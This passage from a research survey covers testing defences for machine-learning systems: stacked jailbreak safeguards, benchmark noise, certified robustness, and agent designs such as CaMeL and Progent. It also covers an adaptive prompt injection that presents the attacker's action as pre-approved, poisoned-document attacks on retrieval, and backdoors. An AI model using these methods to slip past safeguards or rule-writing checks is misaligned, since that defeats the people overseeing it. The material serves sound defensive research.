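Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The safeguards were two text filters, a guard model, two detectors that read the model's activations, a cautionary system prompt, and a component that took a vote over altered copies of each prompt. An automated search attacked each one separately, using 100 harmful requests and three independent runs.

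The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards overlapped measurably more than that. Most of the correlation arose because some requests were much easier than others to get answered, whichever safeguard was in place. The test therefore could not identify which safeguards shared a weakness, although it did show that their failures were far from independent.

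Attacking the complete system was more informative. The table compares the measured results with estimates from testing each safeguard separately. The estimates assume that an attack gets through the stack only if every safeguard missed it in those separate tests, and that the stack refuses a harmless prompt only if at least one safeguard refused it in them.

| System | Measure | Estimate from separate tests | Complete system |
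|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, no guard model | Attacks that succeeded | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | Harmless prompts refused | 60% | 83% |

The estimates overstated both safety and usefulness. The six safeguards together did better than the best one alone, which let through 65%, but the improvement was less than half of that estimated from the separate tests. Together, the safeguards also refused 23 harmless prompts that none had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions, since some safeguards change the text that others receive.

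The guard model blocked far more attacks than any other safeguard, but how much it blocked depended on the attacker. It let through 3% of the attacks from the first search and 19% of those from a language model that rewrote its own prompts, even though the language model had about a thirtieth as many attempts. These results come from small, older models, so the percentages may not apply to commercial systems. In a second test on Llama 2, separate tests also underestimated how many attacks got past the six-safeguard stack.

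### Noise in the scores

Differences between defences can be due to chance, even in a table with the right columns. Beyer and colleagues point out that jailbreak datasets usually have only 100 to 500 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two defences were tested on separate samples of that size, their attack success rates would need to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

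Small choices in the code can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups. The first row shows the set-up with the chat format that Meta recommends and a strict filter for unusable tokens.

| Change to the set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Chat format from a common software library | 85% |
| Token filter from a common GCG program | 78% |
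| Non-English characters and symbols allowed | 73% |
| Model weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A paper could report a gain of 14 points where none existed if it tested its own defence under one set-up and an older defence under another.

Beyer and colleagues also had two popular judge models score more than five million answers. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Jordan found that a simpler method, searching for typical refusal phrases, gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opened with such a phrase and then answered.

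Many tests make a model choose its most probable next word every time, while deployed chatbots usually choose with some randomness. A prompt that looks safe in the test may therefore produce a harmful answer for some users. Always choosing the most probable word doesn't guarantee repeatable results either. When Alotaibi and Ahmed resent the same prompts in different batches, 6.3% of the answers changed, probably because of tiny rounding differences. Their judge also changed its verdict in 4.7% of repeated checks on identical text.

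In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), adding threatening words to the name of a harmless AgentDojo tool lowered benign utility by 5.4 points on tasks that needed the tool and raised it by 5.2 points on tasks that did not. The researchers regard this result as only suggestive. Still, if a defence appears to lower utility by five points, it may take repeated runs to show that the drop is real.

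Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests need fewer resources, let more groups take part, and are large enough to reveal a big effect. If an adaptive attack raises the success rate from 2% to 96%, a small test is enough to show that the defence has failed. The noise matters most when a paper claims that a new defence is a few points better than an old one.

### Columns for a fuller table

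A table that covered these gaps would keep the two usual scores and add the following.

| Column | What to report |
|---|---|
| Shifted inputs | Accuracy on ordinary changes to the data, with and without attacks |
| Unseen attack types | The lowest score as well as the average |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
| False alarms | The rate on realistic traffic, and the expected share of real alarms at a stated attack rate |
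| Utility under attack | Users' tasks completed correctly during attacks |
| Results without the defence | The same attacks and harmless tasks on the unprotected system |
| Source of each refusal | Separate counts for the guard and the model, with the text each received |
| Complete system | Attack success and refusals with all safeguards running together |
| Uncertainty | Number of cases and runs, confidence intervals, and agreement between the judge and people |

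Some of these columns take much more computation to fill than others. Li and colleagues needed 80 attack runs per model to test shifted images, so they used a faster attack than AutoAttack. Measuring over-refusal takes only one answer per prompt, and a tester who has kept those answers can separate the guard's blocks from the model's refusals without generating new ones.

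## Proofs and designs that do not depend on a test attack

Every score in the previous sections depends on the attack used to measure it, and a better attack can lower it. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change in the threat model, including changes nobody has tried. If the proof is correct, even an attacker who moves last and studies the defence indefinitely cannot find a permitted change that alters the answer.

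Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the tester has such a proof. *LiST* (2026), which presents a way to train certifiable models, gives the relationship between the three measures for any one model:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{attacked accuracy}$$

Exact checking takes too long for large networks, so practical methods either prove that an input is safe or give no answer, and they sometimes give no answer when the input is safe. A better proof method can therefore raise the share of inputs proven safe.

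### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in its standard form. The method turns any classifier *f* into a new one, *g*, which gives the answer that *f* gives most often when the image has random noise on it:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

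Here η is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each colour value, and σ sets its strength. To certify one image, the tester follows these steps:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, run *f* on them and note the most common class.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often *f* gives that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit on the true probability of the class that holds with 99.9% confidence.
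4. If the limit is above one half, convert it into a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If the top class has probability *p_A* and the runner-up has *p_B*, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 and a runner-up at 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. No change with a total length below 0.64 can alter the answer. This length is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change one value by the full 255 levels or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

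The proof considers the worst classifier that would still give the top class 90% of the time. With two classes, this turns out to be one with a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance *d* towards the boundary lowers the probability of the top class to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same starting probability keeps at least these probabilities after the same moves. The proof doesn't use the network's gradients, so masking them doesn't make a network appear more robust than it is.

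The tester can only estimate the probability, so the radius is calculated from a lower limit and is slightly smaller. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies give the top class, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius falls to 0.63. Sampling also caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for noise of 0.5, even if all 100,000 copies agree.

On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A deployed system would normally use far fewer copies for a prediction. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius. The guarantee still rules out a wrong class, but the change can bring two classes close to a tie, so the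 system often abstains.

### Certified accuracies beside attacked accuracies

The main alternative to smoothing limits the network itself. A network's Lipschitz constant *L* is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the highest score leads the next by a margin *m*, then for ℓ2 changes the answer cannot change within a radius of

$$\frac{m}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

With *L* = 1 and a lead of 0.7, the radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes a single run of the network, and the guarantee holds with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence, but the designer has to keep *L* small in every layer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters.

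*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses the problem that smoothing needs little noise for small radii but a lot for large ones. It uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image and another to classify the image. The table gives its results, those it reports for ordinary smoothing, and the results for LipNeXt.

| Model | Images | Accuracy at radius 0 | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
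|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| Dual smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 0.50 | 45.3% |
| Dual smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 1.75 | 8.8% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 41.0% | 1.00 | 22.4% |
| Dual smoothing | ImageNet | 74.0% | 1.00 | 48.0% |
| Ordinary smoothing, noise 0.5 | ImageNet | 74.4% | 1.00 | 52.4% |

Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0 in 2019, so the figure has since risen by about 15 points. Ordinary smoothing beats the dual version in that row, but at radius 2.0 its certified accuracy is zero, while the dual version's is 17.0%.

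These figures are hard to set beside the leaderboard scores, which use a limit on each colour value instead of the total length of the change. One conversion is possible. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$$

A certificate with a radius of 1.75 covers every perturbation the usual budget allows. Dual smoothing reaches 8.8% certified accuracy at that radius, while the best model on RobustBench kept 73.71% accuracy under the strongest known attacks.

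Part of that gap comes from the conversion, because a radius of 1.75 also covers changes that the usual budget forbids, such as changing three colour values by the full 255 levels. Another part comes from the smoothing proof, which uses only the class probabilities and so must hold for the worst classifier that fits them. The real network is probably better than that. Making a model certifiable also lowers its accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, raising the noise of an ordinary smoothed classifier from 0.25 to 1.0 cut its accuracy at radius 0 from 86.6% to 48.0%.

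The rest of the gap may be errors that no attack has found yet. Nobody can say how large that part is, because the two figures come from different models and so are not upper and lower bounds on the same true value. A buyer who wants the model most likely to withstand current attacks would choose the adversarially trained one. The certified model is the better choice only if the buyer needs a figure that later attacks cannot lower.

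### Changes outside the certified norm

A certificate covers only changes up to its stated radius. For smoothing, Cohen and colleagues proved that for any longer change, some classifier with the same class probabilities would give a different answer. Extending the guarantee therefore requires knowing more about the network.

The certified distance may also have little to do with what people notice. Brightening every colour value of a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture by one level out of 255 is invisible, but it moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, which is outside a certificate of 1.0. The classifier would very likely still be right, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Small rotations and shifts are usually outside the certificate too.

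A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. If the model confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a valid certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all nearby images. Certified accuracy leaves out such cases because the tester knows the right labels, but a deployed system doesn't have those labels.

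### Bugs in the verifiers

A proof also needs a program to apply it to a real network, and the program can be wrong. In a 2023 competition for neural-network verifiers, one called Marabou reported that it had verified every case in a set of vision transformers. The other entrants could not find a counterexample to any of them, but the organisers later found that the result was unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

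Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. They trained small networks to misclassify inputs they had chosen in advance and to classify other nearby inputs correctly. They then ran AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted error that either attack found. This left 206 hidden errors in 26 networks. A verifier that declares one of these cases safe must contain a bug.

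Three well-known verifiers have wrongly verified networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so for networks with a layer that averages neighbouring values. Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to a shared software library, which calculated bounds as if the averaging window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the fault. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 90% of the cases on one vision transformer and all of them on another. Marabou's developers suspect the cause is how it works with an outside solver, but they have not found the exact fault.

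The verifiers made no false claims on most of the networks, and a fourth verifier, PyRAT, made none on any of them. The networks had only 10 to 75 input values, so the results don't show how often verifiers fail on realistic models. The organisers of the verification competition have since adopted the test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every case has a counterexample, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) adds a second type of network.

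The hidden errors also show that attack-based tests can miss known mistakes within the budget, since five million PGD steps found none of them. They were hard to find because they lay extremely close to the boundary between classes, typically within 0.001 in the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured.

A bug in the library differs from a successful new attack because developers can correct the code and rerun the proof, and the theorem remains true. Sun and colleagues also checked their theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but this does not check the code that runs the network.

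### Designs that limit what an agent can do

Certificates of this kind have not carried over to language models. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, at radii comparable to those for convolutional image networks. A transformer's attention layers have no fixed Lipschitz constant. A prompt also has no natural perturbation budget for a certificate to cover.

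For agents, designers have looked for guarantees outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem not by recognizing hostile text better but by fixing the query's structure before inserting the user's text, so the text could not act as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and data, so these designs enforce it with ordinary software around the model.

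CaMeL does this by fixing the plan in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the notes of Tuesday's meeting to Anna. A model that sees only this request writes a short program that finds the notes, looks up Anna's address and sends the message. An interpreter then runs the program. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, that instruction cannot add a step to the program, even if it would fool any language model. The interpreter also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call.

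Progent leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against a list of rules. For example, a rule might allow payments only to one account. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them as the agent reads new information. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL, which requires a rebuild, but an attacker can try to manipulate the model that writes the rules. The Progent paper reports that the system cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

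### The adaptive evaluation of Progent

The 1.0% came from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and results on fixed attacks had been misleading for the filters. Progent's designers also wrote adaptive attacks on the model that writes the rules, and these attacks succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. In 2026, researchers at the security company LaunchSafe ran a similar test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules. Their injection described the attacker's action as a harmless step that the user had already approved, to try to make the model loosen the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three applications and ran the whole test three times.

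| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Attacks on Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted to the defence and 2.6% afterwards. An attacker who used the better attack for each application would average about 4.8%, so the 2.6% figure is weak evidence for the defence. The researchers think their disguise made the injection sound less like an order, so the agent itself was less likely to obey. The workspace tasks also lower every average, because attacks there failed even without a defence.

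In the test, one obvious attack on the rule-writing model failed, and AutoDojo's automated attacks had little more success against Progent. Neither test used gradients or a search as large as the one that broke the filters. LaunchSafe builds products on this kind of design, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

### The cost in usefulness

In the same test, Progent cut the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. On Slack tasks, the share fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many calls to the language model, because Progent used the model to write and update its rules.

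CaMeL's effect on task completion depends heavily on the model. Its designers reported that OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with the defence, compared with 84% without it, and used almost three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues found a much larger drop in task completion with GPT-4o-mini. A weaker model may often fail to write a correct plan before it has seen the data.

Some tasks don't fit these designs. If a user asks an agent to read an email and do whatever it requests, the agent's next actions have to depend on the outside text. CaMeL and some similar systems then ask the user to approve the action. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading, and an attacker can write the email to exploit this habit.

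### Attacks that remain possible

An attacker can still try to reach the goal using only actions that the rules permit. For instance, if an agent may pay invoices, a false invoice from an approved supplier might get through. The LaunchSafe researchers did not test such attacks and regard them as the next experiment to run.

These designs also restrict the agent's actions but not the text it writes. A poisoned document can still make the agent write a misleading summary, which the user then believes. The CaMeL paper states that the system is not meant to prevent this.

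Private information can also leak indirectly. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. In one, an attacker can make the program fail with an error only if some private fact is true, then learn the fact by watching whether a later step takes place.

All of this assumes that the system correctly identifies which data to trust. If a user pastes text from a hostile web page into a request, the system treats the attacker's words as the user's own. FIDES, a related system that labels data as trusted or untrusted, treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a programmer who forgets a label could cause the same problem.

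Like an image certificate, CaMeL's protection therefore holds for a stated set of attacks, and an attacker's best option is to look for one outside that set.

### Vassilev's theorem

Filters that decide which prompts to accept have no comparable guarantee, and Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argues that they can never have one. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. IEEE Security & Privacy later published the proof. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* summarises the conclusion as being that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the system disregard them.

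The proof uses a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Pick a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
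3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*. The program then outputs that *x*.
4. This program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed number for everything else. If *n* is a million and the rest takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever stopped, a program much shorter than *n* would have output *x*, and the statement the checker had just accepted would be false. The checker therefore never accepts the statement for any forbidden prompt, even where it is true.

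The true but unprovable statement in Vassilev's argument is about the length of the programs that can output a prompt. A filter does not need to know that length to block the prompt. For example, a filter that refuses everything blocks every prompt, even though the theorem applies to its checker too. The proof therefore does not establish that an unprovable statement leads to a successful jailbreak. Vassilev also argues, more convincingly but without a formal proof, that language offers endless ways to hide a harmful request from a finite set of rules.

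*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies more directly to filtering. It considers a guardrail that decides which programs an agent may run. The guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. If a program's behaviour is what makes it dangerous, no guardrail can be both sound and complete unless all programs are dangerous or none are. A finite list of banned programs cannot even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

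This result does not rule out a sound guardrail that also blocks some harmless programs. Image certification and CaMeL have the same kind of limitation, since certification fails to cover some robust images and CaMeL prevents some legitimate work.

Real systems also accept only prompts up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, a table with the right verdict for each prompt would be a perfect filter, though it would be far too large to build. Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for this case, but in one of the two branches of its proof, the statement about program length is false, so it can't be the true but unprovable statement needed for the theorem.

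Even if some prompt defeats every usable filter, knowing that it exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. For example, an attacker knows that one of the possible 128-bit keys will decrypt a message, but trying them all at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Vassilev accepts that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt, and he recommends constant searching and updating to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

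The evidence that current filters are weak comes from experiments that measured how much effort an attack takes. For example, Nasr and colleagues' search typically needed a few dozen queries when it succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

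## What the publication record shows about why the cycle repeats

By 2019, researchers knew why most image defences had failed and had detailed advice on how to test defences. Conferences kept accepting defences with the same faults, probably partly because of how researchers write, review and reward papers.

### Counts of defences, attacks and re-tests

Other researchers test few published defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten defence papers on arXiv, the main preprint server, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier defences. They gave the estimate in a footnote and didn't explain how they had counted, so it is only a rough guide. One re-evaluation can also cover many defences, so the ratio doesn't mean that nine defences in ten went untested.

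Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, had each received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing defences. The total is 150 to 300, though some papers may be counted more than once. Carlini and three others had just finished a two-month study that re-attacked thirteen defences.

Papers about attacks of any kind are much more common than papers that test published defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. This is compatible with Carlini and colleagues' estimate, because Zhang counted any paper about exploiting a weakness, whether or not it tested a published defence.

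Zhang's ratio depends heavily on the choice of surveys. One survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Together, the 16 surveys cite 1.40 attack papers for each defence paper, with some papers counted more than once. Without the black-box survey, the ratio falls to 1.10.

The balance between attack and defence papers also differs between research communities. Among the papers Zhang classified, security venues published 189 on attacks and 90 on defences, while AI venues published 332 and 297. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML each had more defence papers than attack papers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counted 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on altered inputs at two major security conferences in 2023. Zhang concludes that researchers get too little reward for defence work.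 But without submission numbers, the counts can't show whether reviewers prefer attack papers or receive more of them.

### How often designers test against adaptive attackers

The most complete count of adaptive testing covers backdoor defences. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers proposing defences against such attacks, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, with roughly 67% doing so at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

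Abad and colleagues also write in their introduction that designers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defence. Their own count contradicts this, but it shows only whether a paper considered such an attacker, not how good the attack was. The five attacks designers used most often all dated from 2021 or earlier.

No comparable count appears to exist for language-model defences. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine faults, such as leaking test data into training or not identifying the exact model version. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults found in them. The nine faults did not include the lack of an adaptive test, and many of the papers used language models for other security work, such as finding bugs in software.

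Nasr and colleagues criticise weak tests and cite eight works that reused fixed sets of known attacks, but they don't measure how common the practice is. Some newer papers take adaptive testing more seriously, though they are too few to show that the field as a whole has changed. Derya and Sunar call adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims, and RETA's designers began by measuring how earlier defences failed under adaptive attack.

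### Carlini's three causes

Carlini suggests three reasons why conferences keep accepting broken defences: proper tests are difficult, too few reviewers can judge them, and designers have little to gain from thorough testing.

The best-supported explanation for the cycle is that defences are difficult to test. Most designers in the 2020 study had run adaptive tests and still overrated their defences. They often knew about gradient masking and argued at length that it did not explain their results, but according to Carlini, those arguments were wrong in every case. Ignorance of the problem therefore can't be the whole explanation.

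Carlini's point about reviewers is partly a matter of numbers. Suppose a conference receives 75 defences, and each has only a 2% chance of going to a group of reviewers who can't judge its tests. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is

$$1-0.98^{75}\approx 78\%$$

The 2% figure is invented, because Carlini gives no data on reviewers' expertise. The calculation shows only that a few weak papers could pass review even if reviewers were usually competent.

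The third cause is incentives. A designer who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini thinks designers have limited time and little reason to spend it on strong attacks that nobody requires. He doesn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose. His explanation is plausible, but it is one experienced participant's judgement. He doesn't compare the acceptance rates of papers with strong and weak tests, a comparison that would be the best evidence for it.

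Some researchers think reviewers can also be too suspicious. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* criticises reviewers for rejecting defences because an adaptive attack might exist, without having a particular one in mind. It describes an ICLR 2020 submission that a reviewer dismissed as "merely a clever version of gradient masking", but takes no position on whether that defence worked. Suspicion alone doesn't show that a defence fails, but so many similar defences had failed by then that reviewers had good reason to ask for an adaptive test.

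Zhang makes the related complaint that an attack paper needs only one success, while a defence has to work in every setting. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since robustness is a claim about the worst case. Zhang has a stronger case against attacks that work only in unusually favourable conditions. For example, some attacks that reconstruct private training data work best when the model processes one training example at a time.

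### Sabre

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading security conference, accepted a paper on an image defence called Sabre for 2024. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, argues that reviewers could have rejected the paper based on its own figures.

The designers reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the scale. The classifier then has to give the same answer for every image, and with ten digits it will be right only about 10% of the time. Carlini and colleagues had used this example in their 2019 advice.

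Another figure showed 83% accuracy on clean images and 94% under attack, so the attacks in the paper were less effective than leaving the images unchanged. An attacker always has that option, so accuracy under the best attack can't be higher than 83%.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini traced the problem to a bug in the code used to test Sabre, which transforms each image before classifying it. The code used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) on this step, so the attack followed a substitute gradient when the real one would have worked better. Carlini changed one line to remove the substitute, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

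The designers replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. It contained an extra component, not described in the paper, that rounded numbers. The new test had the opposite bug, in that it did not use BPDA on the rounding. Carlini added BPDA there, again by changing one line, and broke the second version.

The designers then said that this version also needed adjusting to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini wrote to them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but did not receive the adjustment. He published his account in early May 2024. The designers sent new code later that month, with about 300 lines of changes, and he broke it by disabling one line.

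Carlini reports that the designers considered the added component a detail not fundamental to their method and left it out of the paper for lack of space. They said accuracy was higher under attack because the defence removed noise from the images. Carlini accepts that code may contain bugs, especially after researchers tidy it for release. He objects that if the defence needs the new component to resist his attack, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the component can't explain the failure. Noise removal doesn't justify the accuracy figures either, because an attacker could submit the unaltered image.

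S&P had accepted a paper with a similar error the year before. The paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel by up to 1 is already enough to turn the image into any other. These two papers show that reviewers at a top conference can miss basic errors, though not how often they do.

### Privacy defences

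Weak tests have misled researchers in other parts of machine learning too. In a model inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs a trained model's private training data, such as the face of a person the model recognises, by using the model itself. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) point out in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that designers often test defences with the same attack at its published settings, even when the defence alters the gradients that attack depends on.

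Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and made its initial steps ten times larger. They then measured how often a separate classifier recognised a reconstructed face as the right person. The table gives their results for four models trained on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. The last two columns show how far each defence lowered this rate from the undefended model's, in percentage points.

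| Model | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Reduction, standard | Reduction, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | | |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 71.8 | 27.7 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 42.2 | 9.6 |

NegLS works partly by suppressing the gradients that the attack follows. One of the new losses is designed to keep a gradient even when the model is very confident. For a target person *c* among *C* people, it is

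$$L=-\sum_j q_j\log p_j,\qquad q_c=1.05-\frac{0.05}{C},\qquad q_j=-\frac{0.05}{C}\;\text{ for } j\ne c$$

where *p_j* is the probability the model gives to person *j*. The gradient with respect to the target's logit is *p_c* − *q_c*. With ordinary cross-entropy, *q_c* is 1, so the gradient shrinks to zero as *p_c* approaches 1. With the new loss it levels off at about −0.05, and the attack can go on improving the face.

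All three defences still reduced leakage, so they did not fail as completely as many image defences had. Smith and colleagues also applied the same simple changes to every model, and attacks tailored to each one might do better. The measured success rate also depended on which classifier judged the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, it rose from 43.0% to 90.1% when an adversarially trained classifier judged the same reconstructions.

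Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, studied a different kind of leak. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens for a language model, learns its vocabulary from training text, and rare strings in that vocabulary can reveal whether a particular dataset was included. Earlier researchers had proposed two defences, ignoring strings that occur too rarely and randomising the order in which the tokenizer builds its tokens, but had tested them only against static attacks. Jain, Upman and Gowda found that attackers who knew about the defences could still detect datasets at the vocabulary sizes that commercial models use. Randomising the order did not help because the evidence lay in which tokens existed, not in their order.

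### Poisoned documents and backdoors

Many chatbots look up documents before answering a question, so an attacker may be able to change their answers by planting false documents. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) designed a defence against this and then broke it. The defence screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks the retrieved ones by how trustworthy they seem, and compares answers from three language models.

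| Questions from Natural Questions | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack success | 79% | 1% |
| Adaptive attack success | 56% | 62% |

The adaptive attacker changed only the format of the planted documents, leaving out the copied question at the top and adding a believable title. All 500 test documents then passed the first check. The new format weakened the attack on the undefended system, where success fell from 79% to 56%, but the defence no longer helped. On a second set of questions, the adaptive attack succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it.

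The later checks failed because they all relied on the same retrieved documents. When most of those documents were false, the three models agreed on the false answer. Agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 when the attack almost always succeeded. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the defence to work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were planted, but measured a limit of about 21%.

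Some defences fail even against attackers who don't adapt. Abad and colleagues tested 16 backdoor defences against five published attacks, in more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet, only one defence stopped the attacks while keeping accuracy high, at roughly 66% to 80%. The others let the attacks through or ruined the model's accuracy on clean images. More than 73% of the defences in their survey had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller and simpler, while only about 20% had been tested on ImageNet.

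The evidence on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, is more limited. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) mentions case studies in which Rando and colleagues found similar problems there.

Progent, which limits an agent's actions, is an exception to this pattern. It did not perform worse under the adaptive attack in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, although that test was small and preliminary.

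### Checklists

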